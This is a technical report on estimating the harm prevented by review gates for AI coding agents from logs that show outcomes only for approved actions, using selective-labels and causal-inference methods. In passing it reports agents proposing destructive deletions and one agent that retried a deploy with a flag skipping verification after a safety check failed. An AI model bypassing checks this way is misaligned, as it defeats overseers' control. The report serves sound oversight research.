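# Estimating the effect of AI oversight from logs that show outcomes only for approved actions

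## What a review log records, what it leaves out, and which effects it could measure

AI agents are programs in which a language model takes actions, such as running commands, editing files and sending requests to other services. Some of these actions can destroy or leak data, so developers often have a person or an automated system review proposed actions and either approve or block them. The software logs these decisions and what the approved actions returned. That log is the obvious place to look for evidence of how much harm the review prevents, or what would happen if it were stricter or looser.

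The log has no outcomes for blocked actions, which are the cases in which review may have prevented harm. Only actions that ran have consequences that someone can eventually observe. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, because an earlier decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. Estimating the effect of oversight from such data requires a defensible estimate of what would have happened if the blocked actions had run. Established methods exist, many of them decades older than AI agents, but they work only under conditions that a given log may not meet.

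### From proposal to log entry

Coding agents are the best-documented case. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post by Anthropic about its coding agent, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent lists the branches on the remote server, builds a pattern that matches some of them and issues a command to delete those. The command is a proposal, meaning an action that an agent asks to take and that has not yet run. A reviewer, which can be a person or an automated system, approves or blocks each proposal. Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model as its reviewer, and an automated reviewer is also called a gate. Every reviewer has a review rule that turns the information it receives into an approval or a block, either by a fixed threshold or with some probability. Auto mode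 blocks this command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

If the reviewer had approved, the branches would be gone, and either a colleague would have discovered a week later that a month of work had vanished, or nobody would ever have missed them. Someone could have recorded which of these happened. Because the reviewer blocked the action, the branches are still there, and examining them cannot show which outcome would have followed.

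OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* describes the same sequence for its coding agent, Codex. The agent works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can read, write and reach. When it needs to cross that boundary, it requests approval, and a separate reviewer agent decides and returns a rationale. Execution continues if the reviewer approves; otherwise, the main agent receives an instruction to find a materially safer path or to stop and ask the user.

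Codex and Claude Code both log the permission step separately from the execution. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists one Codex event for the decision (approved or denied, and whether the answer came from a configuration file or from the user) and another for the result (duration, success, and a snippet of output). Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code's traces give each tool call one segment for the time spent waiting on permission and another for the execution. A rejection can still leave a row in the log. One event in Anthropic's documentation includes an error message and a result size alongside a field that reads either "accept" or "reject". After a rejection, such a row cannot contain the command's effects, because the command never ran.

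Even for approved actions, the log does not record whether the action did harm. A command that deletes the wrong branches counts as a success if it ran and returned no error, so a person or model has to judge the harm afterwards. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an AI triage agent that starts from a security alert and reads the original request, approval decisions and tool results in the Codex log, to help the security team tell expected behaviour from honest mistakes and real trouble. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), a model re-graded flagged sessions on a severity scale from 0 (such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (such as leaking a company's entire source code). These labels are proxies for the harm that people care about. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats errors in such proxies as a separate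 problem from missing outcomes, though the two interact. Even a perfect method for filling in the missing outcomes of blocked actions would carry over any errors in the labels of approved ones.

By default, Anthropic's traces also redact the user's prompt, the details of the tool's input and the content the tool returns, and an administrator has to turn on logging for each. An organisation that kept the defaults may know when a shell command ran but have no record of what the command was, and no statistical method can recover it later.

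### How often reviewers approve

Claude Code users accept most permission prompts: 93% according to Anthropic's post of March 2026, and 97% according to its post of August 2026. Neither post describes the sample behind its figure, so the rise is weak evidence that users have grown more lenient. At a 97% acceptance rate, about 300 of every 10,000 proposed actions are rejected and have no recorded outcome.

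The nearest comparable numbers come from OpenAI. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated reviewer had a 99.1% approval rate on requests to leave the sandbox in internal traffic. This rate was measured against requests that users had approved, so it is closer to a rate of agreement with users than to a plain approval rate. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Those denials are about 1% of reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions, so the approval rate is 99% or 99.93% depending on the denominator.

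That choice of denominator matters because much of what an agent does is never submitted for review. In Claude Code's auto mode, edits inside the project directory and file reads bypass the gate. Under manual review, users create standing permissions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks altogether. An estimate from a review log therefore covers only the proposals that reached a reviewer and excludes harm from actions that a standing permission allowed.

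A 97% approval rate is, on its own, weak evidence about safety. It could come from users who read every prompt from an agent that rarely proposes anything dangerous, or from users who press "yes" without reading. Anthropic leans towards the second explanation for many users. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them, which supports this explanation by showing that they are capable of saying no. Stronger support comes from an experiment in which only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers stopped a planted dangerous command. The experiment could separate the two explanations because the experimenters knew which command was dangerous, and an ordinary log doesn't record that.

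Counts of blocks are just as easy to over-read. The August post reports that at Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial, and it presents this as evidence that the gate is useful and does not slow legitimate tasks. That may be true, but the figure does not support it, because a gate that blocked actions at random could produce the same 10%. Judging whether the blocks were useful would require knowing what the blocked actions would have done.

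The same post describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside Anthropic. One was a mass process kill across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs on a cluster), with queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of GPUs' worth of training jobs. A reader can judge the probable consequence from the command alone, and few would disagree. The branch deletion is harder to judge, as are most cases near the boundary of what a user authorised. A handful of examples shows that a gate sometimes prevents serious damage, but not how much damage it prevents in total.

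### Notation and three quantities

A little notation makes it possible to say what is missing. For each proposal:

- X is the information in the log at the time of review, such as the tool, the command and the user's request, so far as logging covers them.
- A is 1 if the reviewer approves the proposal and 0 if the reviewer blocks it.
- Y(1) is the harm if the action runs, and Y(0) is the harm if the reviewer blocks it.

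Y(1) and Y(0) are what statisticians call potential outcomes. Each proposal has both of them, and the decision determines which one becomes real. The outcome that occurs is therefore

Y = A·Y(1) + (1 − A)·Y(0).

Harm can be a yes-or-no matter, coded 1 or 0, or a severity score or a sum of money. The formulas stay the same.

This report often uses two functions of X. The approval probability e(X), also called the propensity score, is the chance that the reviewer approves a proposal with logged information X. The outcome model m(X) predicts the harm from executing such a proposal. Analysts fit it on approved actions because the log shows outcomes only for those.

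With these, one can ask at least three different questions, and people who want to know "whether review works" often switch between them.

The harm if everything were executed is the sum of Y(1) over all proposals, both approved and blocked. It describes the agent without a reviewer, so it is the figure to use when deciding whether the agent needs one. Treating the list of proposals as fixed is a simplification, because if the proposals blocked early in a session had been executed, the agent might have proposed different actions later.

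The harm averted by the present rule is the harm that the blocked proposals would have caused if executed, minus the harm that followed the blocks, or the sum of (1 − A)·[Y(1) − Y(0)]. This is closest to what people usually mean by effective oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose to assess the effectiveness of human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also hold that good oversight should reduce the risks that human intervention introduces, which is a reason to keep Y(0) in the formula.

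The harm under a changed rule is what would result if a different reviewer, or the same gate with a different threshold, had handled the same proposals. Write π(X) for the probability that the new rule approves a proposal with information X. The expected harm is then the sum of

π(X)·Y(1) + (1 − π(X))·Y(0).

In computer science, estimating such a sum from data collected under another rule is called off-policy evaluation. The other two quantities can be calculated from the same sum. Setting π(X) to 1 everywhere gives the harm if everything were executed, and subtracting the harm under the present rule from that total gives the harm averted.

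An engineer can find out which of last month's proposals a new version of a gate would have approved by running it on them, provided that the log kept the gate's inputs. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls decision systems with this property backtestable and points out that human decisions lack it, because nobody can find out how a person who has already answered a prompt would have answered it under different instructions. An evaluation of a changed gate therefore lacks only the outcomes, while an evaluation of changed instructions to human reviewers also lacks the decisions, so π(X) is itself a guess.

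### The harm that follows a block

When a reviewer blocks an action, Y(1) is missing, but somebody could observe Y(0) by following up what happened after the block. Analysts seldom do this and instead assume that Y(0) is zero. D'Amour's account of lending similarly treats the outcome after a refused loan as a known fixed value and ignores it. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives a reason for this practice. The cost of a rejection can be "unknowable" because it may depend on an outcome that nobody observes. If the cost is the same for everyone, however, a modeller can set it to zero without loss of generality.

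The declaration hides more for a coding agent than for a loan, because a block seldom ends the agent's task. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the agent continued by a safer route after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. According to Anthropic, Claude Code returns a denial to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the software hands over to a human, or terminates the process if there is no human to ask.

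So when a blocked action is counted as zero, an overnight job may have stopped at eleven to ask a question and sat idle until the developer returned in the morning, or a security fix may never have gone out. The agent may also have done the same damage with a different command. This can happen with a retry gate, which lets the agent try something else after a block, but not with a stopping gate, where a block ends the episode. In one of the incidents that led to auto mode, an agent's deploy command failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with a flag that skips verification.

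Counting the harm from every blocked action as zero also biases the comparison between review rules. Executed actions sometimes cause harm, so no block can count as a mistake, and the rule that blocks everything scores best. Wei's formulation avoids this because an acceptance that turns out well earns a positive score, one that turns out badly earns a negative score, and a rejection scores zero. Harm averted gives no credit for actions that turn out well. It is a sensible thing to estimate, but anyone who uses it to choose a review rule also needs an estimate of the work that the blocks delayed or prevented.

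### A worked example

In an invented example of this difficulty, an agent makes 10,000 proposals, of which 8,000 are routine and 2,000 are risky. The reviewer approves 95% of the routine proposals and 40% of the risky ones. If executed, 1% of all routine proposals and 20% of all risky ones do harm. In the notation, X is the kind of proposal, e(X) is 0.95 for routine and 0.40 for risky, and m(X), if the analyst gets it right, is 0.01 for routine and 0.20 for risky. Harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0, and Y(0) is zero by declaration.

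| Kind | Proposals | Approved | Harms after approval | Blocked | Harms if the blocked actions had run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 8,000 | 7,600 | 76 | 400 | 4 |
| Risky | 2,000 | 800 | 160 | 1,200 | 240 |
| All | 10,000 | 8,400 | 236 | 1,600 | 244 |

The last column is not in the log. It follows from the assumptions of the example, and a real analyst would have to do without it. What the analyst has is 8,400 approvals and 236 harms, a rate of 2.81%. Executing everything would have caused 480 harms, so review averted 244. (The overall approval rate, 84%, is lower than the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI report. A larger blocked group makes the arithmetic easier to follow.)

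The 2.81% harm rate among approved actions is lower than the rate across all proposals because the reviewer approves risky proposals less often than others. Risky proposals make up 20% of all proposals but only 9.5% of approved actions. Applying the 2.81% rate to all 10,000 proposals gives an estimate of 281 harms if everything were executed, when the correct number is 480.

The same shortcut is less accurate for the harm averted. Multiplying the 1,600 blocked proposals by 2.81% gives 45 harms, less than a fifth of the true 244. The blocked proposals would have done harm at a rate of 15.25%, more than five times the rate among approved actions, because the reviewer's job is to pick out dangerous proposals. The error grows with the reviewer's skill. A perfect reviewer would block the 480 harmful proposals and nothing else. Its log would contain 9,520 approvals and no harm, so multiplying the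 blocks by the observed rate would give an estimate of zero harms averted instead of 480.

The observed harm rate also gives wrong predictions when the approval rule changes. Suppose a new rule treats routine proposals as before but approves 60% of the risky ones instead of 40%. It approves 8,800 actions, for which the observed rate predicts 247 harms, but the true expectation is 316. For a rule that blocks all risky proposals, the observed rate predicts 214 harms among the 7,600 remaining approvals, but the right answer is 76. The analyst could have found this by counting the harms among routine actions in the log, because the stricter rule approves only actions that the old rule also approved, and the log records all their outcomes.

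The observed rate also does not distinguish a useful reviewer from one that averts no harm. If 9.5% of another agent's proposals were risky and its reviewer approved every proposal, the log would show the same 2.81% harm rate.

Collecting more data of the same kind would not show what the blocked proposals would have done. A log of ten million proposals would only make the 2.81% figure more precise. Based on the log alone, the 1,600 blocked proposals might all have been harmless or all harmful, so the harm averted could be anything from 0 to 1,600. Narrowing that range to 244 requires two assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that, among proposals with the same logged information, approval is unrelated to the harm that execution would cause. Overlap means that every kind of proposal in question had some chance of approval.

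The figure of 244 also depends on the declared zero. If one block in twenty led to a harm, say through a retry that got past the reviewer, those 80 harms would reduce the net number averted to 164. Above 244 such cases, about 15% of the blocks, review would have caused more harm than it averted. A gate that blocks seven actions in 720 has few chances to cause harm this way, but it can also avert little, since seven blocks avert at most seven harms if each action can do harm at most once.

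### The same problem in lending, medicine and bail

Lenders use the term reject inference for the attempt to work out how people who were refused loans would have behaved. A bank learns whether a customer repays only if it grants the loan, so a scoring model built from past customers' records has no repayment data on the people the bank turned away. D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted to automate decisions on small loans that human officers had until then made. The automated system was easy to check where it refused loans the officers had approved, because repayment records existed, but there were no records for loans the officers had refused and the system would have approved. The two changed rules in the worked example differ in the same way, which is a problem for agent developers, who mostly want to know whether they can safely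 block less.

In medicine this problem is called verification bias. Doctors confirm a diagnosis with an invasive or expensive test only in patients who already look ill enough to justify it, so studies of a cheaper test often know the true answer only for those patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) traces the discussion to papers by Ransohoff and Feinstein in 1978 and by Begg and Greenes in 1983, and adds a recent example. Schubert and colleagues trained three models to read electrocardiograms, using patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation. The models ranked such patients by risk fairly well, scoring between 0.740 and 0.770, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among patients whom doctors had not tested, they scored between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than chance.

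Their explanation is that doctors also send patients with unremarkable electrocardiograms for catheterisation when something else about them is alarming. Within the tested group, an unremarkable electrocardiogram was therefore associated with disease, and a model trained on that group could learn the association as if it were physiological. Some of the drop may come from measuring a different outcome, because the untested patients had no catheterisation result and Schubert and colleagues had to judge the predictions by major cardiac events within 30 days. But the same failure appeared in a simulation they built, where they knew the truth for everyone. If reviewers of AI agents also act on signs that the log doesn't record, approved actions could mislead an analyst about which blocked actions were dangerous, as well as how many.

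The term "selective labels" comes from research on bail decisions. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) wanted to compare algorithms' predictions with judges' decisions. Whether a defendant will miss a court appearance can be observed only if the judge releases them. Judges do not release people at random, and they respond to factors that no dataset records and that may affect whether the defendant returns. A review log has the same data structure, with an agent's proposal in place of the defendant and approval in place of release.

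## The two assumptions that let approved actions stand in for blocked ones

An analyst who uses approved actions as evidence about blocked ones has to make two assumptions. The first, unconfoundedness, is that approval did not depend on unlogged signs of danger. Bail judges, for example, decide partly from things that no dataset records, so the defendants they release may differ from detained defendants who look the same on paper. Reviewers of AI agents can create the same difference between approved and blocked proposals. The second assumption, overlap, is that every kind of proposal in question had some chance of approval. If reviewers block one kind every time, the log has no outcomes for that kind.

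### From approved actions to all proposals

Both need help from a third assumption, consistency, which connects the potential outcomes to the log. It holds if the harm that follows an approval is the harm Y(1) that the notation refers to:

if A = 1, then Y = Y(1).

This assumption can be false, even though it looks like a definition. As D'Amour explains, it makes the outcome depend only on the decision about that case, not on how somebody reached it or what they decided about other cases. A person who approves a command may watch it run and interrupt it if something looks wrong, while a gate does not, so the same approval can lead to different amounts of harm. One decision can also change the consequences of another. For example, deleting a database does less damage if the reviewer blocked an earlier proposal to delete its backup.

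In symbols, unconfoundedness is

Y(1) ⊥ A | X,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Among proposals with the same logged information, knowing which ones the reviewer approved would not help anyone predict which would do harm. Other authors call this ignorability, selection on observables or, when the outcomes are missing as they are here, missing at random.

Overlap is

e(X) > 0 for every X in question.

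Textbooks usually give the condition 0 < e(X) < 1, which is required for estimating the average effect of a treatment on everyone. Harm averted concerns only blocked proposals, which are the untreated cases here. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, note that estimating the average effect on untreated cases requires only e(X) > 0. If a reviewer approves every request to list files, for example, there are no blocked requests of that kind for which to estimate harm. If Y(0) is set to zero, evaluating a changed rule requires overlap only for the kinds of proposal that the rule would approve.

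Write E[·] for an average over proposals. The average harm if everything were executed, E[Y(1)], then follows from the log in three steps.

1. E[Y(1)] = E[ E[Y(1) | X] ]. The overall average equals the average of the averages within each kind of proposal. This is arithmetic and needs no assumption.
2. E[ E[Y(1) | X] ] = E[ E[Y(1) | A = 1, X] ]. Unconfoundedness lets the analyst restrict each inner average to approved proposals. Overlap ensures that each kind has approved proposals to average over.
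3. E[ E[Y(1) | A = 1, X] ] = E[ E[Y | A = 1, X] ]. Consistency replaces the potential outcome with the observed one.

The outcome model m(X) estimates the inner average in the last line, so the result is E[m(X)]. The outer average still covers blocked proposals as well as approved ones, because the log records X for both.

In the worked example, 76 of 7,600 approved routine actions did harm, as did 160 of 800 approved risky ones. So m(X) is 0.01 for routine actions and 0.20 for risky ones. Routine proposals are 80% of the total and risky ones 20%, so E[m(X)] is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.048, or 480 harms in 10,000 proposals. The harm averted is E[(1 − e(X))·m(X)], which is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.0244, or 244 harms.

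The same assumptions appear wherever an earlier decision hides outcomes. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study how accurate and how fair an algorithm can be in that situation. They get a single answer from the data if they assume selection on observables and a slightly stronger form of overlap, but only a range of possible answers if they put no restriction on the selection process.

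### Human reviewers and automated gates

A developer who reviews a proposal to delete a directory may remember copying it an hour ago or know that a colleague is still using it, but the log contains neither fact. D'Amour calls such unrecorded considerations "intangibles" and says they prevent unbiased estimates of the missing outcomes. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a social worker who weighs what callers said when deciding whether to recommend investigating suspected child maltreatment. In *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, advisors target support using what they learn in meetings about students' struggles and personalities, while the algorithm has only administrative data.

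A variant of the worked example shows how far off the estimate can be when unconfoundedness fails. Suppose half of the 2,000 risky proposals target a disposable test system and half target a live one, and the reviewer knows which is which but the log does not record it. The reviewer approves 60% of the test proposals, which do harm 10% of the time if executed, and 20% of the live ones, which do harm 50% of the time. That produces 600 test approvals with 60 harms and 200 live approvals with 100 harms, so the log still has 800 approved risky actions and 160 harms. But the 1,200 blocked risky proposals would have caused 440 harms instead of 240. An analyst who assumed unconfoundedness would still report 244 harms averted, when the true number was 444.

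The estimate is too low here because the reviewer used the private knowledge well. If that knowledge misled the reviewer, the estimate could be too high.

A reviewer can break unconfoundedness without being especially accurate. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, examined how emergency physicians decided whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score with nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the physicians. To test whether the physicians also used information outside those inputs, Alur and colleagues paired patients with nearly identical inputs and repeatedly swapped the decisions at random within pairs. If the physicians had used no other relevant information, the real decisions should have matched the outcomes about as well as the swapped ones. The real decisions matched better, which is strong evidence that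 the physicians were using information the score lacked.

Some unlogged influences on a reviewer's decisions are harmless to the analyst, or even useful. Alur and colleagues cite research on judges who gave longer juvenile sentences after unexpected defeats of Louisiana State University's football team. If a reviewer's approvals depended on football results, the oversight would be poor, but its effect would be easier to estimate. As long as the results were unrelated to how dangerous the proposals were, similar proposals would receive different decisions, which would create overlap without confounding.

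A fixed automated rule has the opposite problem. Suppose a gate calculates a risk score from the command and the user's request, and blocks everything that scores above 0.7. If the log keeps all of the gate's inputs, X determines A completely. Among proposals with identical X, the decision never varies, so it cannot be related to Y(1), and unconfoundedness holds by construction. But e(X) is 0 above the threshold. Step 2 of the derivation requires the average harm among approved proposals at each X, and above the threshold there are no approved proposals to average. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions a philosophical difficulty in thinking about the other potential outcome when e(X) is 0 or 1. For an agent's command the difficulty is mostly practical, because we can imagine running a blocked command but the log doesn't record what would have happened.

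The guarantee of unconfoundedness also depends on what the log records. If the gate uses the user's prompt but the log redacts it, as Claude Code's traces do by default, the gate's decisions depend on information missing from the log, much as a person's do.

Describing proposals more coarsely can restore overlap, but it violates unconfoundedness if the omitted details predict harm. Suppose an analyst replaces the risk score with the name of the tool and finds that the gate approved some shell commands and blocked others. The blocked commands are still the ones with higher scores. They carry the same risk as the approved ones only if the score is unrelated to harm among shell commands, in which case the gate is useless for those commands. Otherwise, dropping the score replaces a lack of overlap that the analyst could see in the logs with confounding that the analyst can't see.

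Many current gates are language models, which can give different answers to the same input if the software samples their output with some randomness. Even when its inputs are logged, such a gate could approve some proposals that it would block on another run. How often this happens has to be measured for each gate. An experiment can avoid both problems by assigning review at random. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) gave agents' tool calls an equal chance of review or direct execution, so neither hidden knowledge nor a fixed rule decided which calls ran without review.

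### Choosing X when the log is text

Most of what a log records about a proposal is text, such as the user's request, the command and the conversation so far, and the analyst has to decide how much of it to include in X. Including more makes unconfoundedness more plausible, because X then captures influences that would otherwise be hidden. It also makes approval easier to predict, which pushes e(X) closer to 0 or 1. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues argue that analysts usually notice the benefit but underestimate this drawback.

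Strict overlap requires e(X) to stay between some margin η and 1 − η, so no classifier can predict the decision from X with accuracy above 1 − η. When X has many dimensions, strict overlap also forces approved and blocked proposals to have nearly the same average on most of them, unless the dimensions are strongly correlated. For a numerical representation of text with a thousand dimensions, assuming strict overlap can therefore amount to claiming that approved and blocked proposals hardly differ on average, which is implausible if the reviewer is competent.

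Analysts still want to use the text because it can contain information that structured data lacks. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, reproduce an intensive-care note about a patient who was confused, became agitated at any intervention and refused to keep an oxygen mask on. The structured fields of the record contain none of this, although it may affect both the treatment and the outcome. But most words in such a note are unrelated to the treatment or the outcome. Zhang and Cai simulated treatment decisions that depended on a single hidden factor and had good overlap by design, then estimated the treatment probabilities from many sparse features that were only indirectly related to that factor. As they added features, the estimates moved towards 0 and 1, and the share below 0.03 or above 0.97 rose rapidly.

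Extreme estimates can thus mean either that reviewers decide almost mechanically from the logged text or that the model for e(X) has fitted noise. Testing the model on proposals it was not trained on helps to tell these apart. If reviewers approved 2% of the new proposals that the model gave a 2% chance of approval, the overlap really is poor, but if they approved 30%, the model's estimates are wrong.

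One response to the overlap problem is to summarise the text before adjusting for it. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) learns a representation that keeps enough information to account for confounding but discards enough to avoid the overlap problem. Zhang and Cai select a small set of words and test whether adjusting for it leaves an association between treatment and outcome that it should have removed. This test can expose a bad selection, but the method assumes that the full text contains all the confounding information, so it cannot recover a decisive fact that only the reviewer knew.

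A useful criterion for including information in X is whether it affects harm as well as approval. The danger of a command affects both. If one reviewer is stricter than another, the reviewer's identity affects only approval. Adjusting for it would then reduce overlap without reducing confounding, unless the stricter reviewer also receives more dangerous proposals. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues recommend looking for methods that generalise this advice by removing information about who gets treated while maintaining unconfoundedness.

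### Information recorded after the review

X should exclude anything the decision could have influenced. In a review log, this means excluding the reviewer's rationale, the command's output and duration, later security alerts, and whatever the agent did next. An analyst can include these by accident, for example by converting a whole session transcript into a numerical representation instead of only the part before the decision.

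Some of this information reveals the decision itself. If the transcript contains a message that permission was denied, a model can predict the block perfectly, and overlap disappears even if the reviewer decided at random. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, study a related problem in which the treatment is a property of the text, such as the positive tone of a product review. Words like "loved" and "hated" define the treatment, so a representation of the full text encodes it. They remove those words before learning the representation, and in their simulations this improves overlap and reduces bias. They advise against removing everything that predicts treatment, because confounders predict it too. In a review log, removing everything recorded after the decision is simpler than removing a list of words.

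Adjusting for information recorded after the decision can also bias the estimate, even if that information doesn't reveal the decision outright. Suppose that in the worked example a security alert follows 75% of harmful actions and no harmless ones. Of the 160 harms among approved risky actions, 120 trigger an alert, which leaves 40 harms among the 680 actions with no alert. Blocked actions cannot trigger an alert because they never run, so an analyst who adjusts for alerts compares the 1,200 blocked risky proposals only with those 680 actions. Applying their 5.9% harm rate gives an estimate of 71 harms instead of 240.

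Earlier decisions in the same session can go into X. If the reviewer had already blocked two proposals when the present one arrived, that fact was available at the time and may have affected both the reviewer's decision on it and what the agent proposed.

### What an analyst can check

The analyst can use the log to check overlap by estimating the approval probability e(X) for every proposal and comparing its distribution among approved and blocked ones. The blocked proposals with low values need the most attention. Where e(X) is 0.02, the reviewer approves one proposal for every 49 blocked, so each approved action has to represent 49 blocked ones.

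A quicker way to check overlap is to measure how well a classifier predicts approval. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues prove that the share of cases with e(X) between η and 1 − η is at most the error rate of the best possible classifier divided by η. Neubrander and colleagues prove the same bound for representations of text and point out that it also holds with any classifier's error on new data. A low error therefore shows that overlap is poor, but a high error may just mean that the classifier is bad.

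High approval rates make this bound tight even without a trained model. According to Anthropic's August 2026 figure, users accept 97% of permission prompts, so always guessing "approved" has an error rate of 3%, and at most 30% of prompts can have an approval probability between 0.1 and 0.9. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer denied seven of the 720 reviewed actions, so the limit is about 10%. These low limits are less of a problem for estimating harm averted than they look, because they partly reflect proposals that are almost certain to be approved, and those are harmless. That estimate depends on whether the few blocked proposals resemble any approved ones.

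No similar check exists for unconfoundedness, the assumption that approved and blocked proposals with the same X would do equal harm, because the log has no harm figures for the blocked ones. The two versions of the worked example produce identical logs, although one has 244 harms averted and the other 444. Alur and colleagues could test for hidden information only because they had retrospective judgements of whether each patient, admitted or discharged, should have been in hospital. To run the same test on a review log, an analyst would need to know what the blocked actions would have done. Agreement between several estimation methods does not test unconfoundedness if they all assume it.

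### Overlap in practice: refusals in chat logs

Kireyev (2026) published overlap diagnostics for decisions made by language models in a study of a related problem. The study, *RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"), tested whether a chat model's refusal makes users less likely to continue the conversation. Refusing corresponds to blocking a proposal, and answering corresponds to approving it. The outcome is whether the user writes again after the model's first reply. The log records this after both refusals and answers, so there are no selective labels. But estimating what refused users would have done if the model had answered still requires comparable conversations in which it did answer.

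For X, Kireyev used a 1,024-dimensional representation of the user's first message and a moderation system's risk score for that message. Both are based on text written before the refusal. The analysis covered messages with a risk score above 0.01, sent to 15 models in two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Four of the models appeared in two samples each, giving 19 combinations of model and sample.

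The argument for unconfoundedness is that these models generate text with some randomness. One request appeared word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo, which refused it nine times and answered it once. Chance is a convincing explanation for that difference, but less so when the requests only nearly match. In one such pair, one message asked for something to say when cursing at neighbours and the other for something to say when destroying someone's house, and the model may have responded to that difference. Kireyev acknowledges that the representation could also miss signs of an attempt to trick the model, and adds a sensitivity analysis of how strong such a hidden influence would have to be to change the results.

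Adjustment greatly changed some results. Users of the model Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the adjusted difference was 3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Users who send risky messages are less likely to continue whatever the model does.

Kireyev measured overlap by how well X separated refused from answered conversations, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Most of the LMSYS combinations scored between 0.62 and 0.83, and their estimated refusal probabilities were widely spread. Nine of the ten WildChat combinations scored between 0.88 and 0.95, and many of their conversations had estimated refusal probabilities near 0 or 1. Kireyev therefore repeated each estimate using only conversations with a refusal probability between 0.1 and 0.9. This is called trimming, and it generally changes the population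 that the estimate describes. Among the 13 combinations with enough data for a precise estimate, trimming moved the result by at most 3 percentage points.

Llama-2-13b-chat was not in that group. It refused 68% of the risky messages, and nearly half of them had an estimated refusal probability above 0.9. It had 1,608 refusals to study, more than most of the models that qualified, but too few comparable answers. The full estimate was a drop of 24.5 points with a confidence interval 23 points wide, and trimming reduced the drop to 18 points. Kireyev observes that the models whose refusals an operator most wants to audit can be the ones whose logs have the least usable variation. The same could be true of a strict and consistent gate, since its most predictable blocks have the fewest approved counterparts.

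## Weighting approved actions by the inverse of their approval probability

When reviewers approve some proposals of a kind and block others, an analyst can use the approved ones to represent the blocked ones. Inverse-probability weighting (IPW) does this by giving each approved action the weight 1/e(X), where e(X) is its approval probability. For example, if reviewers approve 40% of risky proposals, each approved risky action gets a weight of 2.5, because it represents itself and 1.5 blocked ones. IPW doesn't require a model of which actions do harm.

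The estimate of the harm if everything were executed is then a sum over all proposals, in which blocked ones contribute zero:

Σ A·Y / e(X).

This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, introduced in 1952 for surveys that reach some people more easily than others. In the worked example, the 76 harms among approved routine actions become 76/0.95 = 80, and the 160 among approved risky ones become 160/0.40 = 400, for a correct total of 480. To estimate the harm averted, the weight is (1 − e(X))/e(X), which leaves out the approved action and counts only the blocked proposals it represents. That gives 4 harms averted among routine actions and 240 among risky ones.

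When e(X) is known, the estimator is unbiased, so it would be right on average if the reviewer decided on the same proposals many times. *A First Course in Causal Inference* proves this line by line, in four steps for a single proposal.

1. E[ A·Y / e(X) ] = E[ A·Y(1) / e(X) ]. The term is zero unless A = 1, and then consistency makes Y equal to Y(1).
2. This equals E[ E[A·Y(1) | X] / e(X) ]. It averages within each X first, where e(X) is a constant.
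3. This equals E[ E[A | X]·E[Y(1) | X] / e(X) ]. Unconfoundedness allows the split, because approval and harm are unrelated once X is fixed.
4. This equals E[Y(1)]. E[A | X] is e(X) by definition, so the two cancel.

Dividing by the approval probability requires overlap, meaning that every kind of proposal has some chance of approval. If reviewers never approve some kind, the formula still gives an estimate, but it leaves that kind out of the sum, as if it were harmless. If the reviewer in the example had blocked every risky proposal, the estimate would have been 80 instead of 480. The weights would have added up to 8,000 when the log held 10,000 proposals, and that mismatch would be one warning sign.

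### A wrong approval probability

If the analyst ignores the difference between the two kinds of proposal and uses the overall approval rate, 0.84, for both, the estimate is 236/0.84 = 281 harms. Applying the harm rate among approved actions to every proposal gives the same answer. Equal weights don't change the mix of approved actions, which has too few risky ones compared with the proposals.

The weights still add up to 10,000, so checking their sum does not reveal the problem. A better check is to compare the weighted approved actions with all proposals on every feature in the log, though this cannot detect differences in features that were not logged. Here the 800 approved risky actions would represent 800/0.84 = 952 risky proposals, but the log contains 2,000. *A First Course in Causal Inference* recommends checking balance in this way before looking at any outcomes, so that the analyst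 cannot choose weights that give a welcome answer.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

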